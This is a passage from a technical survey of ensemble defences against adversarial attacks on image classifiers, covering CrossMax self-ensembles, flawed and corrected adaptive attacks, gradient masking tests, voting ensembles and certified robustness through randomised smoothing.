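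Yet the second step greatly increased measured robustness. At a budget of 4/255, Fort and Lakshminarayanan report 4% accuracy under attack with neither subtraction, 4% with the first alone and 22% with both in this order. Since the second step hardly ever changes the classifier's answer, it probably raised accuracy by weakening the attack rather than by improving the classifier.

### How CrossMax hides a shared weakness

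The same three-member example shows how this can happen. Before the attack, member C has logits of 6, 2 and 0, and all three members rank "dog" first. Suppose a perturbation raises the cat logit by the same amount in every member and leaves the other logits unchanged. This is the perturbation an attacker most wants to find, because it works against all three members at once.

| Rise in every cat logit | Dog minus cat, averaged logits | Dog minus cat, CrossMax |
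|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.43 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 2.1 | 0.23 | −0.1 |

The averaged margin shrinks from the start. The CrossMax margin stays at 1 until the first member is fooled, because the second step subtracts the highest cat score, which rises as fast as the others. An attack that starts at the original image therefore gets no gradient from CrossMax in this direction. But CrossMax gives the wrong answer at a rise of 2.1, where the averaged ensemble is still right, so in this example it is easier to fool even though it is harder to attack by gradient.

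While all members rank "dog" first, the gradient of the ensemble's cat score is the gradient of one member's cat score minus that of the member closest to answering "cat". Following this gradient pushes the closest member back towards "dog", and whatever the two members' gradients have in common cancels. The dog score provides no gradient because, under the third-highest rule, it stays at exactly zero as long as at least three layers rank "dog" first.

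Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe part of this behaviour as a strength. The member that supplies the decisive score changes as the attacker targets it, which they compare to a game of cat and mouse. This hinders attackers who differentiate through CrossMax, but attackers do not have to use that method.

### The claimed accuracies

The table gives the percentage accuracy of versions of the ResNet-152 on clean images and under the version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences, at 8/255. The last row is the best entry that *Ensemble everything everywhere* lists from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences.

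| System | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 89.2 | 41.4 | 65.7 | 25.0 |
| Layers combined by CrossMax | 87.1 | 53.1 | 65.7 | 46.3 |
| Three such networks combined | 90.2 | 71.9 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| The same, with light adversarial training | 87.0 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 51.3 |
| Best earlier defence | – | 73.7 | – | 42.7 |

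The models in the first three rows used no adversarial training, which made their scores remarkable. ADP's lead over an adversarially trained network was remarkable in 2019 for the same reason. The CIFAR-10 scores come from 128 images, so a score of 71.9% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

The paper also lists lower accuracies, which AutoAttack recorded while it ran. For the network that used only several resolutions, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 21.9% after the second attack, about half the headline figure. For three combined networks on CIFAR-100, it was 37.3% instead of 48.2%, which is below the best earlier defence. The headline figures seem to come from feeding the finished images back to the network. With fresh noise, the network may correctly classify an image that fooled it during the attack. This is a fair way to estimate a randomised classifier's expected accuracy,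 but the gap shows how many of the attack's successes depended on a particular draw of the noise.

The light adversarial training used one-step examples. Tramèr and colleagues found in 2017 that training on such examples can teach a network to mask its gradients, so the higher score that followed may not reflect greater robustness.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for gradient masking by replacing CrossMax with a plain mean in an adversarially trained self-ensemble for CIFAR-100. Accuracy under attack fell from 57.8% to 40.6%. They reasoned that it would have fallen much further if CrossMax had been masking the gradients. But both versions included the random noise, which could mask the gradients in both. Testing CrossMax on the perturbations that fooled the version with the mean would have been a more telling check.

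### Readable perturbations

The most striking evidence for the defence was that attacks on it produced recognisable images, whereas attacks on an ordinary network produce what looks like noise. Given 400 gradient steps, an attack turned a pear into two apples and a cloud into a snowy mountain. Starting from a uniform grey image, it produced recognisable examples of all 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Fort and Lakshminarayanan propose the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", that a model whose adversarial examples typically make sense to people will also be robust. If an attacker can make the network classify an image as an apple only by making it look like an apple to people, the network's classification matches theirs.

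The pictures show only where the network's gradients lead. A noise-like adversarial example could still exist within the budget without any gradient pointing to it. The attacks on the pear and the cloud could also change each pixel by up to 128/255, sixteen times the usual budget.

The strongest reason for doubt comes from another experiment in the same paper. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked undefended ordinary classifiers and CLIP, an undefended network that matches images with captions. A plain full-resolution perturbation of CLIP looked like noise. When they built the perturbation as a sum of layers at many resolutions, and added random noise and shifts during the search, it became a clear picture of what the caption described. The search method can therefore produce readable perturbations even when the model isn't robust. The defence applies the same mix of resolutions, noise and shifts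 to the image before classifying it, so every gradient that reaches the pixels has passed through them. Readable gradients also count as weak evidence in the later re-test.

### An attack that exceeded its budget

In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr published that re-test, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, and reported that an adaptive attack reduced the defence's accuracy to almost zero. The defence was due to appear at a NeurIPS workshop the next month. Carlini and Tramèr had also taken part in the 2020 re-tests of ADP, EMPIR and the error-correcting codes.

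Fort could not reproduce the result with his own code, which tracked the size of the perturbation. He explains why in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. It correctly clipped the perturbation to 8/255 within each round, but measured it from the image at the start of that round. Each new round started from the previous round's perturbed image, so the total perturbation could exceed 8/255.

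When Fort ran the code, the largest change to a pixel was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, more than enough to turn any image uniformly grey. One of the published attack's images, with changes of up to 83/255, is plainly distorted.

This evaluation understated the defence's robustness because its attack was too strong, whereas most faulty evaluations of ensembles had used attacks that were too weak. A simple check, subtracting the original image from the final one and looking at the largest difference, would have caught the error. Zhang agreed with Fort's diagnosis in an email of 10 December 2024, and Tramèr publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later.

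### The corrected attack

The corrected report followed in February 2025. Christian Schlarmann had joined the team, as had Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who created AutoAttack. The table compares robust accuracy, in per cent, under the two attacks, both at 8/255.

| Dataset | AutoAttack | Corrected adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9 | 13.6 |

The attack in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* uses only known techniques, each of which removes one obstacle:

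1. Replace CrossMax with the mean of the layers' outputs, so that every layer contributes a gradient and their common direction no longer cancels.
2. Attack this simpler ensemble and transfer the resulting perturbation to the real defence.
3. Average each gradient over many draws of the random noise and shifts (EOT), so that the attack doesn't fit itself to a single draw.
4. Run for more steps.

The first two steps resemble the attack on EMPIR, which ran PGD on averaged probabilities to defeat a majority vote. As with EMPIR, the mean only approximates the ensemble's decision rule, but attacking it works if the attacker can perturb the input enough to fool most of the members. The shared backbone should make this easier.

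The researchers also plotted the loss surface, which shows masking directly. Such a plot shows the loss as a height as the image is moved slightly in two directions. The gradient at one point is a good guide to the next if the surface is smooth, but on a jagged surface it describes only a tiny neighbourhood, so an attack wanders. This defence has two sources of roughness. The first is fresh noise at every point, which makes neighbouring heights differ by chance and can be removed by averaging over many draws. The second is CrossMax, which adds a kink wherever a different layer begins to supply the decisive score, and flat stretches like the one in the three-member example. Averaging over noise can soften these but doesn't restore a gradient that two layers have cancelled, so the attack needs the mean as well.

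Each score comes from a sample of 100 images, so its standard error is about three percentage points. That is too small to explain falls of 51 and 34 points, but it leaves the remaining accuracy uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the true figure could plausibly be 6% or 17%.

### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails on an image, the image may be safe or the attack may have missed an adversarial example. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed measuring how often an attack misses by altering the defence so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, then running the same attack.

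For each test image x, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the budget around x, and others exactly at its limit.
2. Pass them all through the defended network, unchanged except that its last layer is removed.
3. Train a new last layer to give x and the inner points one label and the points at the limit another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Attack the new classifier, starting from x.

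Every point at the limit is now an adversarial example for x, so a sound attack should find one of them or a similar point. Because everything before the last layer is unchanged, whatever obstructed the attack on the original defence will usually obstruct it here too. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the old ones, because a different range could introduce or remove saturation. As a control, they try about as many random points as the attack uses queries. If random guessing also succeeds, the test was too easy to be very informative.

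Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann's team broke the remaining two. A failed test doesn't prove that a defence is weak. Zimmermann's team compares it to an error in line 9 of a proof, which leaves no reason to believe the theorem even though it may still be true.

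*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* reports that the attack scored 60% on this test. In the other 40% of cases, it missed an adversarial example that existed by construction. A failed gradient attack on this defence is therefore poor evidence that an image is safe, and the 10.9% and 13.6% of images that survived may have done so partly because of masking that nobody has yet removed.

### Fort's reply

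Fort also argues that the re-test used a weak version of the defence, taken from a public demonstration notebook. He ran his own adaptive attack, with perturbations of at most 8/255, on a self-ensemble that used all 54 layers of the ResNet-152. The model kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a figure Fort calls preliminary and reports without a sample size.

A stronger model may well do better than 13.6%. But 20% is less than half of both the 46% to 51% that the self-ensembles had scored under AutoAttack and the 42.7% of the best earlier defence. The two sides disagree much less than the titles of their papers suggest. Fort's own attack also showed that AutoAttack had greatly overstated the defence's robustness, and his figure, like the other side's, is an upper bound on that robustness.

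He also argues that the usual score unfairly penalises the model when a perturbation really changes what an image shows, because the model is then right to change its answer. Some of the perturbations that fooled the model within the budget also seemed to fool people. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed two altered images with a short list of classes to choose from. The audience overwhelmingly took a house for a road, as the model did, and consistently took a sea for a mountain.

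That is a reasonable objection to the score, and it probably matters most for small, blurry images like those in CIFAR-100. But two images can't show how often this happens, and Fort says only that it happened "not infrequently". The short list of classes may have steered the audience, and the note mentions no comparison in which people classified the unaltered images under the same conditions. About a third of all test images would have to be such cases to restore the AutoAttack score on CIFAR-100. Making the same allowance for other defences would presumably raise their scores too, so this one's rank would not necessarily improve.

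### Later tests

In his master's thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) independently reproduced the defence. He first rebuilt it from the paper, then switched to the released code, which contained additions the paper had not mentioned, such as randomly shuffling the order of the resolutions. He trained versions with every combination of noisy inputs, shuffling and light adversarial training. Shuffling alone reduced robustness, while all three together gave the best results. Whether CrossMax used the second- or third-highest score made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

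The ensemble did better than the network's last layer in all the harder tests, so combining the layers brought some benefit. But Jabary concludes that "zero-cost robustness", meaning robustness without adversarial training, has still not been achieved. This contradicts the most surprising claim in the original paper. The main evaluation covered only CIFAR-10, partly because the model needed GPUs with 80 GB of memory. It used two gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD, and geometric patterns laid over the images, so it is less demanding than the corrected re-test.

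No independent group seems to have published an adaptive attack on the 54-layer version, for which Fort's preliminary figure is still the only one.

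## Ensembles whose members are robust on their own

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, like most earlier ensembles, tried to gain robustness without adversarial training. A defender can also start with members that already resist attacks. DVERGE with adversarial training, for example, kept about 40% accuracy at ε = 0.03 but lost accuracy as members were added. The fair comparison for such an ensemble is with its best member, because a defender could use that member alone.

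### A vote among defended networks

Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, combined adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in groups of three. They chose from seven training methods: standard adversarial training with PGD and six variants, including TRADES and MART, which balance clean accuracy against robustness in different ways. They trained every network separately and did not penalize similarity, so any diversity came from the initial weights and the training methods.

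Devvrit and colleagues' first mixed ensemble summed the logits of a standard network, a TRADES network and a MART network. Its accuracy under attack was 51.9%, lower than the MART network's 54.9% on its own. On the attacked images, the TRADES network was still right 65.5% of the time and the MART network 66.8%, but the standard network was right only 48.8% of the time, and its logits dominated the sum. The researchers therefore switched to a majority vote, which ignores the size of the logits.

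Since a vote has no gradient, they designed an attack that works on one member at a time. Of the members that still classify the image correctly, each step picks the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability and changes the image to fool that member alone. The strongest version used the steps of AutoAttack's self-tuning PGD. The table gives the ensembles' accuracy under this attack and the best single member's accuracy under AutoAttack, both in per cent. Names ending in AWP, SAT or HE refer to other variants of adversarial training.

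| Voting trio | Best member alone | Vote | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES networks | 54.1 | 54.9 | 0.8 |
| Two TRADES, one standard | 54.1 | 56.0 | 1.9 |
| Standard, MART, TRADES | 54.9 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| Standard, TRADES-SAT, PGD-HE | 54.7 | 59.2 | 4.5 |
| Standard, TRADES-AWP, PGD-HE | 57.6 | 59.8 | 2.2 |

The second row is the best evidence for diversity. Replacing a TRADES network in the trio with a standard network improved the trio, even though the standard network alone kept only 46.9% accuracy, seven points less than a TRADES network. The average cosine similarity was 0.485 between perturbations computed on two TRADES networks, but 0.2 between those computed on a TRADES network and a standard one. The standard network evidently made up for its lower accuracy by failing on different perturbations.

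Summing logits worked better than voting when the members were similar. Three TRADES networks kept 56.4% accuracy when they summed their logits and 54.9% when they voted, which agrees with MORA's finding that voting is usually the easiest rule to defeat. Voting helped in the mixed trio because it stopped one weak member from outweighing two stronger ones.

The reported gains may be somewhat too large. The attack on the vote, like ARC, can undo progress against one member when it takes a step against another, so it may be further from the worst case than AutoAttack is on a single network. A gradient-free attack did less damage than the white-box attacks, so there is no obvious sign of gradient masking. The paper's introduction gives the perturbation budget as 8/255, but its attack settings give 0.03, which is slightly smaller. This difference affects the trios and their members alike, but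 it makes the 59.8% look better next to figures from other papers.

### Adversarial training inside an ensemble

Adversarial training of an error-correcting ensemble can use examples computed on each member separately or on the whole ensemble. Philippon and Gagné compared the two methods on their ensemble of 16 separate networks, each of which predicts one bit, using five PGD steps per training image. Against untargeted PGD with 200 steps at ε = 0.031, the ensemble had 44.2% accuracy when trained on examples computed on each member and 36.4% when trained on examples computed on the whole ensemble.

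Philippon and Gagné's explanation is that an attack on the whole ensemble needs to flip only a few of the 16 bits, so the other members train on perturbations that don't fool them and learn little. Training on separate examples lowered clean accuracy more, to 75.2%, compared with 78.2% for shared examples. Each member outputs one bit and can't classify ten classes by itself, so the ensemble can't be compared with its best member. Philippon and Gagné also did not adversarially train an ordinary network as a baseline.

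*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect a gain. Suppose a dog picture and a cat picture look much alike. One network answers "dog" to both, with a probability of 0.7 on the dog picture and 0.55 on the cat picture. A second network answers "cat" to both, with a probability of 0.7 on the cat picture and 0.55 on the dog picture. Each network is right on only one picture, but their average is right on both. On the dog picture, the second network gives "dog" a probability of 0.45, so the average for "dog" is (0.7 + 0.45)/2 = 0.575, and the average for "cat" on the cat picture is the same.

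Their theorem generalises this example to two networks with limited curvature that tend to be more confident when right than when wrong. It shows that the pair makes fewer errors on such ambiguous images than a single network does on average, but the pair may do worse than its better member. The theorem also concerns neighbouring images in a dataset, not images chosen by an attacker, who would look for perturbations that make the wrong member more confident than the right one.

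Deng and Mu's training method, iGAT, starts from an existing ensemble and computes adversarial examples against the whole ensemble. It then gives each example to one member, favoring members that already do relatively well on it. In an ensemble of eight, the member that gives the correct class the highest probability gets the example about half the time, the next member a quarter of the time, and so on. When the ensemble is wrong, iGAT also penalizes the ensemble's most confident wrong prediction.

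Deng and Mu tested ensembles of eight ResNet-20s with averaged probabilities under AutoAttack at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, iGAT raised ADP's accuracy from 35.5% to 40.4%, but DVERGE's only from 39.2% to 39.5%. The "up to 17%" in the abstract is the relative improvement for ADP under PGD, where accuracy rose from 39.6% to 46.3%. Plain ADP had no measurable robustness at a third of this budget, so the version they started from presumably already included adversarial training. Its clean accuracy of 82.1%, far below the original 93.4%, is further evidence of this.

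The iGAT ablation suggests that specialisation matters. Under PGD, the ADP ensemble kept 42.6% accuracy when iGAT assigned the extra adversarial examples to members at random, and 41.3% when it favoured the members that did worst on them. The extra examples and the penalty account for about three points of the gain, and the choice of member accounts for nearly four more.

Deng and Mu's main results have no single-network baseline, but Dbouk and Shanbhag's results allow a rough comparison. One adversarially trained ResNet-20 kept 45.7% accuracy under their PGD attack at 8/255, almost as much as the 46.3% that Deng and Mu report for their best iGAT ensemble, which has eight networks. The training and attacks differ in detail, so this doesn't prove that the other seven networks add nothing, but the benefit of the ensemble remains unproven.

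### Single networks on RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) allows a wider comparison through its public ranking of defences. It measures CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and uses a lower figure if a stronger attack finds one. Unless a defence has a proof of robustness, the ranking accepts only networks that have useful gradients, use no randomness and run no optimization when they classify. These rules exclude majority votes and random choices between members, which partly explains why ensembles are rare on the list.

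An ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks ranked 22nd on RobustBench in late 2020, with 51.6% accuracy under attack. A single ResNet-50 from a different project had 49.3%. By early 2022, the ensemble ranked 45th among the downloadable models. A single ResNet-18, which is smaller than each of the ensemble's members, reached 51.1%, and another reached 58.5% after training on additional generated images. Single networks also match Philippon and Gagné's ensemble of 16 adversarially trained networks. A ResNet-18 with 83.3% clean accuracy had 43.2% accuracy under a stronger attack than they used.

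The list also shows what a defender can gain by enlarging one network. A WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers and 16 times the basic width. Computation grows roughly with the depth times the square of the width, so this network needs more than six times as much computation as a WideResNet-28-10. The larger network raised robust accuracy from 63.4% to 66.1% in the entries for *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, and from 60.7% to 64.2% in those for *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*.

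Devvrit and colleagues' ensembles of three different networks gained 2.2 to 4.5 points and used about three times the computation of one member. Combining different networks may therefore be at least as good a use of computation as enlarging one, although gains are probably easier from a lower starting point. Extra training images helped more than either, raising a WideResNet-70-16 from 57.1% to 65.9% without adding computation when it classifies.

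More recent standings are available only from secondary lists. The highest entry in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* is a single WideResNet-70-16 with 71.1% robust accuracy. HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10* includes a mixed classifier, which blends an accurate network with a robust one. Its robust accuracy is lower, at 68.1%, but its clean accuracy is 95.2%, so blending mainly avoids the usual loss of accuracy on clean images. The same list includes randomised networks with robust accuracy above 80%, which RobustBench's rules would exclude.

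All of these scores depend on AutoAttack, whose results don't show how close it comes to the worst case. Scionis and colleagues built sets of attacks that matched or beat it on up to 10 of 13 defences in the L∞ norm.

### Certificates from noisy copies

Robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound. Randomised smoothing produces one for almost any classifier, including an ensemble, in four steps:

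1. Make many copies of the image, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and classify them all.
2. Answer with the most frequent class.
3. From the counts, calculate a share p that this class's true share exceeds with, for example, 99.9% confidence. If p is not above 1/2, give no answer.
4. Certify that the answer stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

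Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5, a share of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and a share of 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16.

The formula describes the worst case. If 90% of the noisy copies are classified as "dog", the other 10% get a different answer. The attack is easiest when all the images that get a different answer lie beyond a single flat boundary, which must then be 1.28σ from the original image. Moving the image 1.28σ to this boundary puts half the copies on the other side, so "dog" no longer has a majority. For any other arrangement, the attacker has to move the image at least as far.

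Gradient masking can't inflate this radius, because the calculation uses only the classifier's answers and involves no attack. The calculation requires many noisy copies. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same answer, p is only about 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the network or ensemble inside it.

### Diverse gradients need large margins

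Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, a different group from the inventors of DVERGE, worked out what makes an ensemble certifiably robust. Let each member's margin be the probability it gives the correct class minus the probability it gives some other class. Let m be the average margin over the members, and |g| the length of the average of their margin gradients. If β limits how fast the gradients can change, an averaged ensemble resists every L2 perturbation shorter than r if, for every wrong class,

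|g| ≤ m/r − βr

It can resist them all only if, for every wrong class,

|g| ≤ m/r + βr

For linear members, β is zero, so the two conditions coincide and the ensemble fails at a distance of m/|g|, as in the √K calculation. Diverse gradients shorten the average gradient, but how short it has to be depends on the margin.

Suppose three members have margin gradients of length 1, with r = 0.5 and β = 0.2. Orthogonal gradients reduce |g| from 1 to 0.58. The table applies both conditions.

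| Gradients | Length of average, \|g\| | Average margin, m | Certainly robust if \|g\| is at most | Certainly not robust if \|g\| exceeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 | robust |
| Identical | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | not robust |
| Orthogonal | 0.58 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | robust |
| Orthogonal | 0.58 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | undecided |
| Orthogonal | 0.58 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | not robust |

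At a margin of 0.4, the ensemble is robust with orthogonal gradients but fails without diversity. Orthogonal gradients are not enough at a margin of 0.2. If the margin is below βr², which is 0.05 here, the first condition fails even when the gradients cancel completely, because curvature alone might change the ensemble's prediction.

The paper calls diverse gradients and large margins "sufficient and necessary", which is too strong. The ensemble in the first row is robust without any diversity, and short gradients would work as well as diverse ones. An ensemble needs a margin that is large enough relative to the length of its average gradient.

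The condition can't certify much by itself. Ordinary networks have a very large β. Yang and colleagues prove that smoothing the members' probabilities with noise reduces β to at most 2/σ². But a margin can't exceed 1, so the first condition still fails for every radius beyond 0.71σ. They therefore use the condition to guide training and certify the finished ensemble by ordinary randomised smoothing.

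Their training method, diversity-regularised training (DRT), adds two penalties for each pair of members that both classify a noisy image correctly. The first is the length of the sum of the two margin gradients, which is small when the gradients are short or point in different directions. The second grows as the members' margins shrink. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for ResNet-110 networks. "Noise" means ordinary training on noisy images, and SmoothAdv adds adversarial training of the smoothed classifier.

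| Training | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, one network | 47.4 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 10.5 |
| Noise, three averaged | 53.6 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 11.8 |
| Noise with DRT, three averaged | 57.9 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 20.8 |
| SmoothAdv, one network | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 18.2 |
| SmoothAdv, three averaged | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 19.6 |
| SmoothAdv with DRT, three averaged | 60.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 24.1 |

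At a radius of 1.5, averaging three SmoothAdv networks adds 2.3 points, and DRT adds another 6.1. The last column can be compared with the usual L∞ results, because an L2 radius of 1.75 just covers the L∞ budget of 8/255. At that budget, the best ensemble is provably correct on 24.1% of images, apart from a small sampling risk, while the best single network on the secondary lists classified 71.1% correctly under attack. This gap between proven accuracy and accuracy under attack is much larger than any gain from diversity.

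The evidence doesn't show how much of DRT's gain comes from diversity. Yang and colleagues removed each penalty in turn and found that both helped, with the gradient penalty more important at large radii. But that penalty also shortens each member's gradient, which would make a single network more robust too. The control experiment for TRS had already shown that a penalty on steep losses can produce most of the improvement in robustness. MACER, a method that trains one network for a large certified radius, reached 23.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5, nearly as high as three averaged SmoothAdv networks.

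DRT's gains were also smaller on ImageNet. At a radius of 2.0, it raised the certified accuracy of three SmoothAdv networks from 28.2% to 30.4%, but it lowered their accuracy at radius zero from 55.2% to 49.8%.

A defender can also shorten the average gradient by choosing how much weight each member gets. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) does this for certificates that need no noise. The method bounds each member's margin from below by a linear function, then searches for weights that make the coefficients of these functions partly cancel. Equal weights can't guarantee this cancellation when there are only a few members.

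### Averaging as a way to reduce variance

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, explain the gain from a plain ensemble without any training for diversity. They average the logits of networks that differ only in their random seeds. In their model, the gap between the top two logits on a given image has a fixed mean and two random parts. One part varies between training runs and the other varies with the noise. Averaging k networks multiplies the variance of each part by

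(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

where ζ is the correlation between two networks. From 50 ResNet-20 networks, they estimated ζ as about 0 for the training part and 0.82 for the noise part.

If the networks are roughly linear over the range of the noise, the second figure is also the cosine between their margin gradients. That cosine is far above the roughly 0.2 that Adam and colleagues measured between ordinary networks, which suggests that training on noisy images makes members much more alike.

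Suppose, for example, that the mean gap is 1.5 and both parts are normally distributed with a variance of 1 in a single network. If σ = 0.5 and the sampling error is negligible, the certified radius is 0.5 times the mean gap divided by the gap's total standard deviation.

| Networks | Training variance | Noise variance | Share of correct answers | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.856 | 0.53 |
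| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.913 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.939 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.949 | 0.82 |

In this calculation, most of the gain comes from the first few members, and nearly all of it from the training part. But the calculation overstates the gain because it treats the result of training as if it changed with every noisy copy of an image. Once a network is trained, the training part is fixed for each image, and only the noise part varies. When this is taken into account, the radius averages about 0.76 for single networks and 0.82 for ensembles of ten, a gain of about 7% instead of 46%.

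The measured gains are mostly closer to the lower figure. The table shows results for ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The average radius counts an image as zero if the classifier gets it wrong or gives no answer. The last two columns give certified accuracy in per cent. Consistency training teaches a network to give the same answer for different noisy copies of an image.

| Training | Networks | Average radius | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 |
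|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 0.535 | 42.2 | 10.8 |
| Noise | 10 | 0.648 | 49.8 | 15.0 |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 48.8 | 22.4 |
| Consistency | 10 | 0.756 | 49.4 | 26.2 |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 0.707 | 46.0 | 28.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.730 | 45.8 | 30.4 |

Ten networks increase the average radius by 21% with noise training, 7% with Consistency and 3% with SmoothAdv. On ImageNet, three networks increase it by 11%, 8% and 5%, respectively. Ensembling thus helps least when training has already made each member steady under noise, as the variance explanation predicts. Each certified accuracy comes from 500 images and has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the smaller differences in the last two columns are uncertain.

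Horváth and colleagues also found that three ResNet-20 networks with noise training had a larger average radius than one ResNet-110, with only 47% as many parameters. With Consistency training, five ResNet-20 networks were needed, with 79% as many parameters as the ResNet-110. They compared an ensemble of ten, which used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with a single network given ten times as many copies, so that certifying either took the same amount of computation. The ensemble still certified more images at most radii. The single network did better only at radii too large to certify with 100,000 copies, even if every copy had received the same answer.
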